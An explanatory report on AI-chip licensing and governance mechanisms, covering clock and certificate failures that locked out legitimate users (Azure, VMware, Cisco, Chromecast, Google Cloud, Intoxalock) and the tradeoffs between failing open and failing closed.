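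The repair made matters worse in seven clusters. Early the next morning, engineers sent these clusters an older version of the server's management program, packaged with an incompatible network component. They had tried the package on one server, where the virtual machines seemed healthy, but had not checked that those machines could reach the network. Because the engineers updated every server at once, all the virtual machines in the seven clusters lost their connections, including those the leap-day bug had never affected. Microsoft did not report all services healthy until 2:15 a.m. on 1 March, 34 hours after the bug first took effect.

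Software that manages accelerators could make the same wrong diagnosis. A chip that rejects a valid license may look broken, so the software might restart it and then move its job to another chip that is about to reject a license too. Restarts also waste license time in Petrie's firmware design, because a chip loses the rest of its license whenever it powers down. If the software treated a failed job as a hardware fault and cycled the power three times, it could waste most of three week-long licenses in little more than an hour.

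In response, Microsoft promised better tests for date errors, a way to tell software faults from hardware faults, and faster alerts. A locked chip should likewise report which check failed and what date its clock shows. Petrie's firmware would output a request for more licenses, which is correct if the owner has run out but would mislead an owner whose chip has rejected a valid license.

Two years before the Azure outage, older models of Sony's PlayStation 3 had the reverse problem. They treated 2010 as a leap year, according to Sony's *PlayStation Network Service Restored* (2010), so their internal date was 29 February when the real date was 1 March. Sony's *PSN Error Update* (2010) warned that a console might reset its date to 1 January 2000, fail to start games and fail to play some rented videos before the rental had expired. The Los Angeles Times covered the bug under the headline *Tens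 of millions of PlayStation 3s disabled by bug* (2010). The rental failures closely resemble a false lockout, because the console blocked videos that customers had paid for and were still entitled to watch.

Sony advised owners not to use the affected consoles, and the problem ended when the internal date moved on to 1 March. A reader who commented on Sony's announcement wondered whether the software had misread the clock's number format. Clock chips commonly use binary-coded decimal, in which the bits for 10 mean 16 in ordinary binary, so the software would have read 2010 as 2016, a leap year. Sony did not confirm this. If the reader was right, the same mistake would have made the software read 2012 as 2018 and skip a real leap day.

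A designer can avoid Azure's mistake by calculating a license's end in seconds. Adding 7,776,000 seconds (90 days) to the start time always gives a real date, while adding one to the year or month can give a date that doesn't exist. The next leap day is 29 February 2028, well within the working life of accelerators on sale now.

### Expiry dates, cycles and random challenges

A license with an expiry date is the simplest kind to understand, but the chip needs a calendar clock that keeps running when the power is off and that owners cannot turn back. Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles instead, because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use. For chips without secure memory, his fallback is a random challenge at every start, and the authorizer's signed answer permits a set number of operations.

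The table shows how a faulty clock would affect an authorized chip under each method, assuming that a dated license has a start date as well as an end date.

| Clock fault | Expiry date | Counted cycles | Random challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | The current license never expires, but the chip rejects the next one as not yet valid | The chip stops if the meter shares its main clock; if the meter has its own clock, the allowance stops falling | No effect on the allowance, though the chip stops if its main clock does |
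| Runs fast | The license ends early | The owner gets the same amount of work if the clock is shared, and less if the meter has its own | No effect, unless the chip sets a deadline for the answer |
| Runs slow | The license ends late, and the chip may reject a new one for a while | The owner gets the same amount of work if the clock is shared, and more if the meter has its own | No effect on the allowance |
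| Resets | The chip rejects every current license until someone restores the date | A power cut loses the rest of the license, and the chip moves on to the next one in its memory | A power cut loses the allowance, and the chip waits for a new answer |

Expiry dates are worst for an honest owner. A slow clock makes a license last longer, but it also delays the start, so a chip that is 13 minutes behind will reject a license that starts now until those 13 minutes have passed. The authorizer can prevent this by giving every license a start date a day in the past. Leaving out the start date would also solve the reset problem, but it would allow missed lockouts, because a chip whose date had gone back to 2000 would accept licenses that expired long ago.

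A cycle counter in the chip does not use dates, so leap-day bugs cannot affect it. They could still stop the authorizer's computers from issuing licenses, but an owner with several licenses in reserve would have time to wait for the repair. Random challenges don't allow such a reserve, because the authorizer cannot sign an answer until it receives the request. Random challenges avoid nearly every clock fault, but they need a working connection after each restart.

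Dates do have one security advantage. A dated license expires even if nobody uses it, while a cycle license can be stored for years. Petrie worries that owners could stockpile licenses and keep running after the authorizer had stopped renewals. He proposes that the chip prove it has used its old licenses before the authorizer issues more, which doesn't require the chip to know the date.

Some later proposals may need accurate timekeeping. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a dedicated processor that would check whether an accelerator keeps to agreed rules. It lists accurate timekeeping as a requirement, so that the rules can include time-based limits. A license that only turns the chip on or off does not need this. For such a license, counting the cycles of the chip's main clock and storing a few licenses in advance would be the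 safest choice for authorized owners, provided the chip has secure memory to record which licenses it has used.

### Comparing clocks to detect tampering

An attacker who slows the meter can make a license last longer. Petrie's consistency check would force the attacker to slow all the meters together. He argues that the owner must lose something when a check fails, such as the remaining allowance, probably because an attacker could otherwise keep trying.

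If a chip loses its allowance whenever its clocks disagree, a single clock failure harms an honest owner. Suppose each clock has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. In a fleet of 10,000 chips with one clock each, about ten clocks would fail, and some of those would run slow, which does the owner no harm. With three clocks on each chip, the clocks would disagree on about 30 chips a year, and all of those chips would lose their allowance.

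A permanent clock fault, like the worn-out clock signal in the C2000, could lock an otherwise working accelerator for good, because a new license would not help. The chip would accept the license, find that its clocks still disagreed, and cancel that allowance too. It could use up all its stored licenses in minutes. If it recorded each one by blowing a fuse, it would also use up part of its lifetime supply of fuses.

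Even healthy clocks never agree exactly. Two clocks that are each accurate to 100 parts per million can differ by up to 200 parts per million. At 1.7 GHz, the speed assumed earlier for Petrie's example license, their counts could diverge by 340,000 cycles every second. If the firmware allowed a total difference of one billion cycles, it would falsely report tampering after 49 minutes. If the limit were a hundred times larger, the false alarm would come after 3.4 days, halfway through the license, and a one-day test would miss it.

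It would be better to compare the clocks' rates over a short period, say a minute, and start a new comparison each time. A limit of 1% would leave plenty of room for normal drift, while an attacker who stayed just inside it would gain less than two hours on a 6.8-day license. The firmware must also allow for deliberate changes of speed, since a chip may slow its main clock when it is hot or idle. Using one oscillator for all the clocks would remove the disagreements, but an attacker could then slow every clock at once without triggering the check.

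A milder penalty is also possible. When the meters disagree, the firmware could reduce the allowance according to the fastest one. Slowing a single meter would then not help an attacker, and an honest owner's license would not be shortened if one stopped. A meter running at twice the proper speed would still use up the license in half the time, though with three meters the firmware could exclude it by majority vote. To discourage repeated attempts, the chip could include a signed count of disagreements in its next license request, and the authorizer could order an inspection or refuse to renew. An attacker would get more chances than under Petrie's rule, but only until the current license runs out.

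Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms in tamper detection should be rare, but their list of design goals gives no number. For some uses, they also want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator. A disagreement between clocks should not trigger that response, because a worn oscillator can produce the same readings as an attack.

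## License, certificate and server checks that refuse authorized users

A chip with an accurate clock and a correct meter can still refuse a legitimate owner, because licensing can fail at any point between the owner's request and the chip's final check. VMware, Cisco, Google and a supplier of court-ordered car locks have each run comparable checks that refused many legitimate users at once.

### From request to enforcement

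A renewal in either of Petrie's designs goes through roughly six steps, and an authorized owner can lose the license at any of them:

1. The owner requests a license for a particular chip. In the 2025 design, a power cut before the answer arrives makes the answer useless, because the security blocks will have new nonces.
2. The authorizer looks up the chip in its records. If a clerk has mistyped a serial number, or nobody has recorded a replacement under warranty, the authorizer's software will not recognize a chip that the authorizer has approved.
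3. The authorizer signs the license. The signing machines may be down or overloaded, or the authorizer may switch to a new key before the chips have the matching public key.
4. The license travels to the chip. The network may fail or the owner's script may pick the wrong chip. One altered bit in the signed file is enough to make the signature invalid.
5. The chip checks the license. The firmware may misread a correct field, for instance because the authorizer has changed the file format and the owner has not yet updated the firmware.
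6. The chip enforces the result. It may accept the license but fail to add the allowance to its meter, or a faulty security block may stay shut with allowance left.

If each of the six steps in a renewal worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 0.6% of renewals would fail at the first attempt. In a fleet of 10,000 chips with weekly licenses, that is 60 failures a week. Trying again would fix most of them. Retrying didn't help VMware's customers in 2008, because every copy of the software had the same defect.

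### An expiry date left in by mistake

VMware's ESX software lets one physical server run many virtual machines. On 12 August 2008, customers who had installed the latest version, 3.5 Update 2, could not start any virtual machines. The software logged that the product had expired, although the customers had paid for it. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributed the failure to "a build timeout that was mistakenly left enabled for the release build". VMware did not explain what the timeout was for, but customers took it to be the kind of cutoff that stops people from using test versions indefinitely.

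Australians were probably among the first to notice the bug, since the date changed there first. *BIG bug in ESX 3.5 Update 2* (Kilham, 2008), a warning posted from an Australian finance company, reported that a server worked with its clock set to 10 or 11 August and failed with it set to the 12th. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected. The software refused only to start a machine or to take over a running one from another server. One customer in the same discussion had switched off a new server to move it into a rack, and afterwards none of its virtual machines would start.

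Setting the server's clock back to 10 August solved the problem at once, but any virtual machine that took its time from the server would then have the wrong date. VMware warned that this could break databases, mail servers and the systems that manage users' accounts. Before setting the clock back, one customer had to ask all the administrators in his department to change their machines' time settings.

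VMware withdrew the faulty version on the evening of 11 August, Pacific time, and aimed to have a patch ready by 6 p.m. the next day. Customers could install the patch without restarting the server, but had to move their virtual machines elsewhere or shut them down for it to take full effect. VMware did not say how many customers were affected, though one customer mentioned more than 500 virtual machines.

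VMware said in its notice that it could not open a licensing backdoor in the meantime because its code had none. Having no backdoor helps prevent piracy, but it left customers with no official override and only a risky workaround.

VMware admitted to a gap in its regression testing, which checks that a new version has not broken anything that used to work. A test with the clock set a few weeks ahead would have exposed the timeout. Chipmakers could easily make the same mistake. A manufacturer that lends out prototypes has good reason to give their firmware an expiry date, but it must then remove that date from the firmware on the chips it sells.

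### Certificates that expire before the equipment does

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization, and it normally has an expiration date. The signer usually has a certificate too, signed by someone else, and so on up to a root certificate, which the checking software trusts without further proof. If any certificate in this chain has expired, a strict check rejects the whole chain.

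That happened to five models of Cisco's vEdge routers, which connect a company's offices under the direction of central controllers. A root certificate expired at 06:57 UTC on 9 May 2023, according to Cisco's *Identify vEdge Certificate Expired on May 9th 2023* (2023). In the sample output that Cisco published, the router's own certificate runs until 19 January 2038 but has the status "certificate has expired". An administrator who had looked only at the end date would have thought the router had nearly fifteen years left. (The 2038 date is another counter limit. It is the last second that a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 can hold.)

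A router that stayed on but lost contact with its controllers could still carry traffic until a timer for such interruptions ran out. If it was restarted, it could not rejoin the network. Cisco told customers not to restart their routers or send them new settings. Once customers had upgraded the controllers, routers that had not restarted reconnected by themselves, but they still needed new software before the next power cut.

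Restarted routers took more work because an administrator had to reach each one without going through the failed network, for example by plugging into it directly, and set its clock back to 5 May. After two or three minutes, the router could read its serial number again and reconnect, and the administrator could then correct the clock. Cisco did not say how many routers were affected. It was still revising the instructions on 13 May, almost four days after the certificate expired.

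Google had a similar failure in March 2025 with second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices, which play video or music sent from a phone. Users quickly traced it to an intermediate certificate (one between the root and the devices) that had expired at 16:44 UTC on 9 March after ten years (Thomson, 2025). Google (2025) never named the cause in its customer updates, but it was very likely the certificate, because the timing fits. Some owners could also set up their devices again after changing the date on their phones to before 9 March, though at least one of them still couldn't stream.

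The error message suggested that outdated firmware might be responsible. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, noted that users have learned to factory reset a broken gadget, and many did. But a reset device had to be set up again, and the setup failed too. On 10 March Google told owners not to reset their devices, but several replied that they already had.

Google began sending out corrected firmware on 13 March and declared the problem fixed on 17 March, after eight days. Owners who had reset their devices also needed a new version of the phone app. It was widely available by 19 March, according to 9to5Google (2025), and Google expected it to reach everyone on 20 March.

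Devices could evidently still download firmware while phones rejected them as untrusted. Otherwise, Google could not have repaired them remotely.

Turning back a clock helped at least some users in all three cases. A chip with dated licenses would have to prevent that, so an honest owner who was locked out would have to wait for the manufacturer or the authorizer to fix the problem.

Cisco handled another expiring certificate much better. Many of its products carry a factory-installed identity certificate that cannot be changed. In a field notice, Cisco (2021) warned that some of these certificates would soon expire and that controllers would then reject the devices. It therefore changed the controllers' software to accept expired certificates that were otherwise valid. Customers did not have to update the devices.

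The controllers can still reject a forged certificate, because they still check the signature. But they lose the protection an end date gives against a stolen key, which would now work until someone blocked it individually. That seems a good trade for a permanent identity. The change apparently did not cover the vEdge root certificate, though, because in 2023 Cisco had to repair versions released well after the change.

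The same distinction would suit a chip. An operating license has to expire, but the chip's identity and the authorizer's public key don't need expiry dates, and a bare public key like those in Petrie's designs has none. But the servers that carry requests to the authorizer would probably use ordinary web certificates, and an expired one could stop renewals for everybody.

### When the checking service crashes

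Google Cloud passes requests to its services through a program called Service Control, which checks that each customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed in every region. The crash disrupted checkout and payment systems at Ventrata, among other Google customers. Ventrata republished Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

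On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers installed it one region at a time to catch faults early, but no policy used the new code yet, so it did not run during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy containing blank fields went into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

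Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere, using a "red button" they had built in. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, much as automatic restarts had spread Azure's leap-day failure. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's preliminary report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gave the length of the whole outage as three hours.

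Customers' existing virtual machines and data streams were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*. New requests failed even when the customer was authorized to make them. Google could not post a public notice for about an hour because its status page was also down.

Google then decided to rebuild Service Control to "fail open", so that it still handles a request when one check breaks. This does little harm when the check enforces a quota, since a few customers might briefly use more than their share. A chip authorizer that failed open would be riskier, because it would let unlicensed chips run.

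Google's other promises apply more directly to chips. It will spread new policy data gradually, because installing code in stages doesn't protect a fleet if the data that triggers a bug arrives everywhere at once. It will also add random delays between restart attempts. Without such delays, thousands of chips could request licenses in the same second after an authorizer's outage and bring the server down again.

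*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule-checking processor with a setting that could cause a failure like Google's. The processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. Those in charge could shorten or lengthen the interval as needed.

Shortening the required update interval from 90 days to 30 would make two-thirds of the chips overdue as soon as the new setting reached them, if owners had spread their updates evenly over the previous 90 days. If someone left the interval blank and the firmware read the blank as zero, every chip would be overdue. The firmware could prevent both failures by rejecting implausible values and by applying a shorter interval only after each chip's next update.

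### Locks that stop cars

An ignition interlock is designed to immobilize a car, whereas the software in the earlier cases was supposed to protect a network or a product. US courts order drivers convicted of drunk driving to install one, and the car starts only after the driver passes a breath test. The device also stops the car from starting if the driver misses one of its regular calibrations at a service center.

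A cyberattack hit Intoxalock, an Iowa vehicle breathalyzer company with about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, on 14 March 2026. The company could not complete calibrations, which some drivers in Connecticut need every 25 to 30 days (CT Mirror, 2026). Drivers due for a calibration could not start their cars, even if they were sober and had kept their appointments. A repair shop in Maine had a parking lot full of stranded cars for at least a week (Security Boulevard, *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded*, 2026). Intoxalock restored its systems on 22 March.

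Reports differ widely on how many drivers were locked out. Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* claims that roughly 150,000 drivers, the company's entire customer base, could not start their cars. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) puts the number in the thousands. The lower figure is more believable because only drivers whose calibration fell due were locked out. If all 150,000 drivers had a 30-day calibration interval and their due dates were evenly spread, an eight-day outage would lock out 8/30 of them, or about 40,000. The real number was probably lower, since the outage seems to have affected mainly the eastern half of the country and some states may allow longer intervals.

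Nobody has publicly explained what kind of attack it was. Intoxalock said it had paused some of its systems as a precaution, which may have caused part of the lockout. An authorizer could face the same choice if it suspected that someone had stolen a signing key. It would want to stop issuing licenses while it investigated, but more legitimate users' licenses would run out each day.

Much less is known about a failure that disabled hundreds of Porsches in Russia in late 2025. Requests for help jumped on 28 November, when cars began losing contact with their satellite-linked alarm modules. Engines shut down and fuel stopped flowing, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). The modules are part of the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-installed security device. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected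 vehicles* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, explains that a car risked immobilizing itself if its module lost its connection.

Nobody had established why so many modules lost contact at the same time. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said the loss of contact might have been deliberate, but no evidence supported this. Porsche, which had suspended its business in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, had not commented by 2 December.

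The Moscow Times reported that some owners got their cars running by disabling or rebooting the module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. A thief could presumably do the same, so the lock stopped paying customers but gave limited protection against anyone who knew these workarounds. A chip designer would want to block such workarounds, and would then have to give owners a legitimate way to get their chips running again.

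### Slow routes and false distances

A location check can also refuse an authorized chip when nothing has broken. The check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light, so each millisecond that a landmark server waits for a reply adds 150 kilometers to the chip's greatest possible distance. But signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Even over a straight cable, the calculated limit is therefore about one and a half times the true distance, and any detour or delay increases it further.

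A chip allowed to run anywhere within 600 kilometers of a landmark in the same country has to reply within 4 milliseconds. The table leaves out the time the chip needs to prepare its reply.

| Where the chip is | Reply time | Farthest it could be | Location verification | Enforced restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km away, straight cable | 3 ms | 450 km | Confirms the location | Chip runs |
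| 300 km away, but the cable route is 450 km long | 4.5 ms | 675 km | Reports an unconfirmed location | False lockout |
| 300 km away, straight cable with 2 ms of congestion | 5 ms | 750 km | Reports an unconfirmed location | False lockout, unless a later attempt is faster |
| Smuggled 380 km away, across a border, straight cable | 3.8 ms | 570 km | Confirms that the chip is within range | Missed lockout |

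When a system only verifies location, a slow route produces a mistaken report that someone can investigate. Supporters of the Chip Security Act favor this approach. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a ping-based check would leave a chip running normally even if somebody moved it. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a stricter option, in which chips stop if they cannot verify that they are near a trusted landmark. Both systems could use the same measurement, so a government could turn a harmless reporting error into a lockout by changing one rule.

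The Action Fund expects such checks to locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). With a single landmark and the speed-of-light rule, the chip would have to reply within 0.54 milliseconds, including its processing time. Over fiber, the landmark could be no more than about 33 miles away even if the chip replied instantly. Without a great many landmarks, a limit this narrow would reject chips that were where they should be.

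The designer could remove the extra 50% by assuming that signals travel at fiber speed, but a smuggler could then use a microwave radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light, to make a chip 600 kilometers away appear to be only 400 kilometers away.

Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply is safer, since congestion can only add delay. If 20% of replies are too slow, and each is slow independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are too slow is about one in ten million. Repetition does not help if a broken cable forces all traffic onto a longer route, because every reply to every chip in the data center is then slow. A landmark failure could likewise affect every site that depends on that landmark. Several landmarks on separate routes would reduce this risk, if the chip needs a fast reply from only one of them.

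The chip also needs its private key to sign its reply, and in the design by Petrie and colleagues, the tamper response wipes that key. After a false tamper alarm, a chip under an enforced restriction would stay locked even if the landmark were in the same building.

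## Choosing whether each fault fails open, fails closed or reduces function

Any check in a governance feature can break, so the designer has to decide in advance how the chip will respond. It can fail open and keep running, fail closed and stop, or switch to a reduced mode. The response can differ by fault, so a chip could stop after a tamper alarm but keep running through a network failure.

### Safe for whom?

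Calling a system "fail-safe" means little unless engineers specify who or what it protects. If an electric lock on an office door opens during a power cut, people inside can escape a fire, but a thief can walk in. If it stays locked, the property is protected, but people may be trapped. Many buildings also connect their locks to the fire alarm, so that an alarm releases the doors. This works well in a real fire and does little harm in an accidental false alarm, but a thief can open every connected door by setting off the alarm.

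In chip governance, "fail-safe" has also described a mechanism that destroys the chip when it loses power. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on sealing an AI chip in an enclosure with a processor that checks the chip's compliance with rules, lists "fail-safes in the event of power loss". Its example is a circuit that needs power to stop a charge of nanothermite, a fast-burning powder, from igniting. When the power runs out, the charge goes off and destroys the chip. This protects a government that fears someone will drain the battery before opening the enclosure, but an honest owner could lose a chip to a flat battery. The memo also suggests batteries and a power supply during shipment, which would make that less likely.

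Computer security has a rule of thumb that sounds more helpful, which is to refuse access unless something expressly permits it. If a programmer forgets a case, a system that refuses by default turns away legitimate users, whose complaints reveal the mistake. If the system admits by default, the mistake can go unnoticed because intruders don't report it.

For a chip, this rule settles what to do when there is no license, but not when the chip holds a valid license and its clock has broken. In that case the permission exists and only the means of checking it has failed. The rule also leaves open how much the chip should refuse and for how long. It works best where a wrong refusal is minor and a complaint can fix it, which would not be true of 10,000 chips stopping at once.

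### The case for failing closed

The argument for failing closed rests on the owner's physical control of the chip:

1. Someone who has the chip can cause many faults on purpose.
2. If a fault makes the chip run without a valid license, causing that fault is as good as forging a license.
3. Attackers will use the fault if it costs them less than other ways around the lock.
4. The chip usually cannot tell a deliberate fault from an accident, so it has to stop after any fault that an attacker could cheaply cause.

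Petrie describes many faults that an attacker could deliberately cause in his 2025 design. The attacker could cut the network connection, make the chip skip a check by disturbing its voltage or firing a laser at it, or rewire the circuits with a focused ion beam. These attacks require very different amounts of effort. Unplugging a cable takes a second and can affect a whole building, while defeating the security blocks with an ion beam would take thousands of precise edits on every chip.

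That difference matters because Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, which he puts at 10,000 or more. If a laboratory needs a week to produce a fault on one chip, a design could fail open when that fault occurs without helping a smuggler much. The third step of the argument therefore fails for such a fault, though it easily holds for a missing network connection.

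David Dalrymple (Davidad), one of Petrie's co-authors on the 2025 overview of these designs, applies the argument to physical attacks in *flexHEG*, a talk on the same kind of sealed enclosure. He accepts that someone can always crush a machine or slice it open, but says that it "should fail bricked", with the machine unusable and its data unreadable. Under the 2024 memo's standard, too, nobody should be able to bypass the check without leaving the device permanently inoperable.

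Davidad was talking only about people who cut into the hardware, though. In the same talk, he says owners should be able to trust the hardware not to restrict their computing except under openly disclosed policies. A counter overflow that stops a chip would violate that requirement. A chip can meet both of his requirements only if it must have good evidence of an attack before destroying itself, and a slow clock or an unreadable license is not good evidence.

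Failing closed also lets an attacker disable a chip by causing any fault that locks it. A competitor or a hostile state might cut the network or flood a data center with corrupt license files. Petrie says that nobody should be able to exploit the security blocks to prevent legitimate use. Each additional fault that locks the chip makes this goal harder to achieve.

### The case for failing open

Most faults are unrelated to attacks. Chips of one design share their defects, so if approved owners hold nearly all the chips of that design, they will also hold nearly all the chips that a common defect stops. The loss may fall even more heavily on owners who left the lock alone, because smugglers who had already defeated it could keep their chips running.

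Those owners would then have good reason to resist the feature or get it removed. Two of the earlier cases somewhat support this. Sony let PlayStation 4 games start with a dead clock battery after the problem attracted publicity, and Google decided to make its quota checks fail open after they caused an outage. But neither company had much to lose by relenting. A government would probably keep an export control longer, although foreign buyers could still switch to a supplier whose chips have no lock.

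Failing open also carries a common-cause risk, because a defect that opens every lock would free all the smuggled chips of that design at once, and nobody would report it. A fleet-wide false lockout would be obvious within minutes and engineers would start repairing it, but a missed lockout could last for years. A designer who chooses to fail open therefore needs another way to detect that the check has failed, such as a signed fault report in the next license request.

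The argument is weakest for faults that an owner can easily cause, such as a lost connection to the authorizer.

### The dispute over kill switches

Public debate has mostly been about whether chips should have a lock at all. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia developed to comply with US export rules. According to the Xinhua report in China Daily (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The report contains no evidence that the H20 had a remote shutdown.

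Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, pointed out that China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to China to resume, and that a security concern in Beijing could jeopardize those sales. A manufacturer could therefore lose customers who suspect its chips contain a lock, even if they don't.

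In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from the same year, Nvidia objected to kill switches in general. It argued that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers, would create a single point of failure and, if built into the hardware, would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Nvidia compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

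Some of these objections don't apply to the published designs. Nvidia objects to secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge, but in Petrie's design the chip's owner requests and loads each license, and the authorizer can only decline to renew it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection about permanence is much stronger, since no update could repair a defect in the circuits of a security block.

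Nvidia also listed some uses of its processors, including CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. It did not say which models these systems use, and those models may be quite different from the accelerators that governments want to control. But if a licensing rule covered both, failing closed could leave a hospital without a scanner.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that location reporting has none of these dangers, because software that only answers pings cannot turn a chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the chip's owner would control the software. The group also says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but that is an overstatement, because the Act only doesn't require them.

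As Infobae notes, officials who learned that chips had gone to the wrong country would know where the chips were but could not disable them. This limit reassures owners but weakens enforcement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, questioned even the location reporting, calling the Act's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

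People who fear that tracking will lead to locking have some grounds. Before Foster and his colleagues introduced the Act, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill that would both track exported chips and prevent them from booting if they were not properly licensed. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, also proposed time-limited licenses to prevent smuggling. The bill he now plans for 2027 would return to that idea.

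### Slower chips, smaller clusters and approved jobs

A chip can also run at reduced speed, rather than running normally or stopping. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a chip that "throttles or turns off" once it has used up its license. Throttling slows honest and dishonest work equally. A smuggler with 10,000 chips running at a tenth of their normal speed still has the equivalent of 1,000 at full speed.

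The CNAS paper also describes a mechanism that limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which prevents them from training a very large model together. This would make a more selective reduced mode, because a chip that lost its license could still run small jobs at full speed. A university department might not notice for days, but a company in the middle of a large training run would have to stop.

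Petrie and colleagues propose a more elaborate fallback, the baseline ruleset. This is a set of uses that the chip always allows, even after its license or its current rules have expired. They compare it to a bill of rights, because it limits how much power the authorizer has over owners. It could cover two kinds of use:

- **Small clusters.** The chips confirm that they belong to a group too small to do anything highly dangerous. They also have to confirm that the group's connection to the outside is slow, since otherwise an owner could link many small groups into a large one. The reasoning is that a malicious user could get this much computing power elsewhere anyway.
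- **Pre-approved workloads.** Authorities sign particular jobs as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. A chip would run these jobs in a cluster of any size.

If authorities signed most of the popular models, many chips could always run under the baseline ruleset and never need a license. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners might apply for one only when they wanted to develop new models. A failure at the authorizer would then interrupt training but leave chatbots and medical software running. This would probably prevent more harm from false lockouts than any other idea in these proposals.

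But the paper warns that bugs or loopholes in a baseline ruleset "could not reliably be fixed later". A government can force owners to update ordinary rules by having the chip fall back to the baseline if they don't. It can't force them to update the baseline this way, because a chip that refused to run under an old baseline would break the guarantee. An owner could therefore keep a useful loophole forever. Owners harmed by a bug would gladly install a correction, but they couldn't if the designer had made the baseline unchangeable so that no government could revoke it.

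The approvals have a similar problem. People may discover that a model is dangerous long after an authority has irrevocably signed it as safe. And if each country could approve its own workloads, it could exempt itself from rules it had agreed with others.

A baseline ruleset also doesn't help a chip if the same fault breaks both the license check and the fallback. Suppose a firmware bug makes chips reject valid signatures. They would reject the operating license, fall back to the baseline, and then reject the signatures on the approved jobs. They also couldn't form small clusters if they used the same signature-checking code to identify one another. The fallback therefore needs its own signature checker, preferably written by different engineers, which is a lot of extra work for a mode that chips would hopefully rarely enter.

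Petrie and colleagues also describe verification without enforcement. The processor in the enclosure would sign receipts for the work a chip had done, and the owner could use them to prove, for example, that no training run had exceeded an agreed size. To show that no receipts were missing, the owner would compare their total with the work the chips could have done, accounting for time they were idle or switched off.

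A fault would then leave a gap in the records, but the chips would keep working. If a bug erased one day of receipts across a whole data center, about 3% of that month's capacity would be unaccounted for. The owner would have to explain the gap, and an inspector might reasonably be suspicious, since a cheat could claim to have the same bug. They could still settle the dispute with other evidence while the chips run.

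Relying on reports works only where someone can punish a violation. A company with offices and export contracts has a lot to lose from a false report, but a smuggler using a shell company doesn't. Petrie and colleagues make the same comparison. Enforced rules stop a violation directly, but they are harder to build and give great power to whoever sets them.

An owner could also make a "binding commitment", which holds a chip to a ruleset for a fixed period and which the owner cannot cancel. Two rival developers might each accept the same limit, and each could verify the other's promise without either depending on an outside authority's rules. But a bug in the ruleset could trap both of them until the period ended, so a short first commitment would be sensible.

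### Weighing the two kinds of harm

For each fault, a designer can compare the expected harm from failing open with the expected harm from failing closed. Failing closed is better if

probability of a deliberate fault × harm of unauthorized use > probability of an accidental fault × harm of a lockout.

Designers have to estimate the probability of a deliberate fault as if the chip failed open, because hardly anyone would bother to cause a fault that locked it. They would therefore be making a serious mistake if they saw no attacks on a fleet that failed closed and concluded that failing open was safe.

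In this example, which uses invented numbers, a chip's usage meters disagree, and the designer can only choose between ignoring the disagreement (failing open) and stopping the chip until someone repairs it (failing closed). Approved owners have 100,000 chips of this design, roughly as many as Nvidia's location tool already covers, and smugglers have 10,000. Each year there is a 20% chance that the smugglers learn to slow a meter on all their chips, and a year of unauthorized use does $10,000 of harm per chip. The expected cost of failing open is 0.2 × 10,000 × $10,000, or $20 million a year.

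Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a defect makes the meters disagree on every approved chip, that engineers take three days to repair it, and that each lost hour costs $3 per chip. The lockout would cost 100,000 × 72 × $3, or $21.6 million, so the expected cost of failing closed is $1.08 million a year. The expected cost of failing open is almost 19 times as high.

The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse that result.

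| Estimate | Assumed value | Value that favors failing open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deliberate fault in a year | 20% | Below about 1.1% |
| Harm from a year's unauthorized use, per chip | $10,000 | Below $540 |
| Chance of a fleet-wide accidental fault in a year | 5% | Above about 93% |
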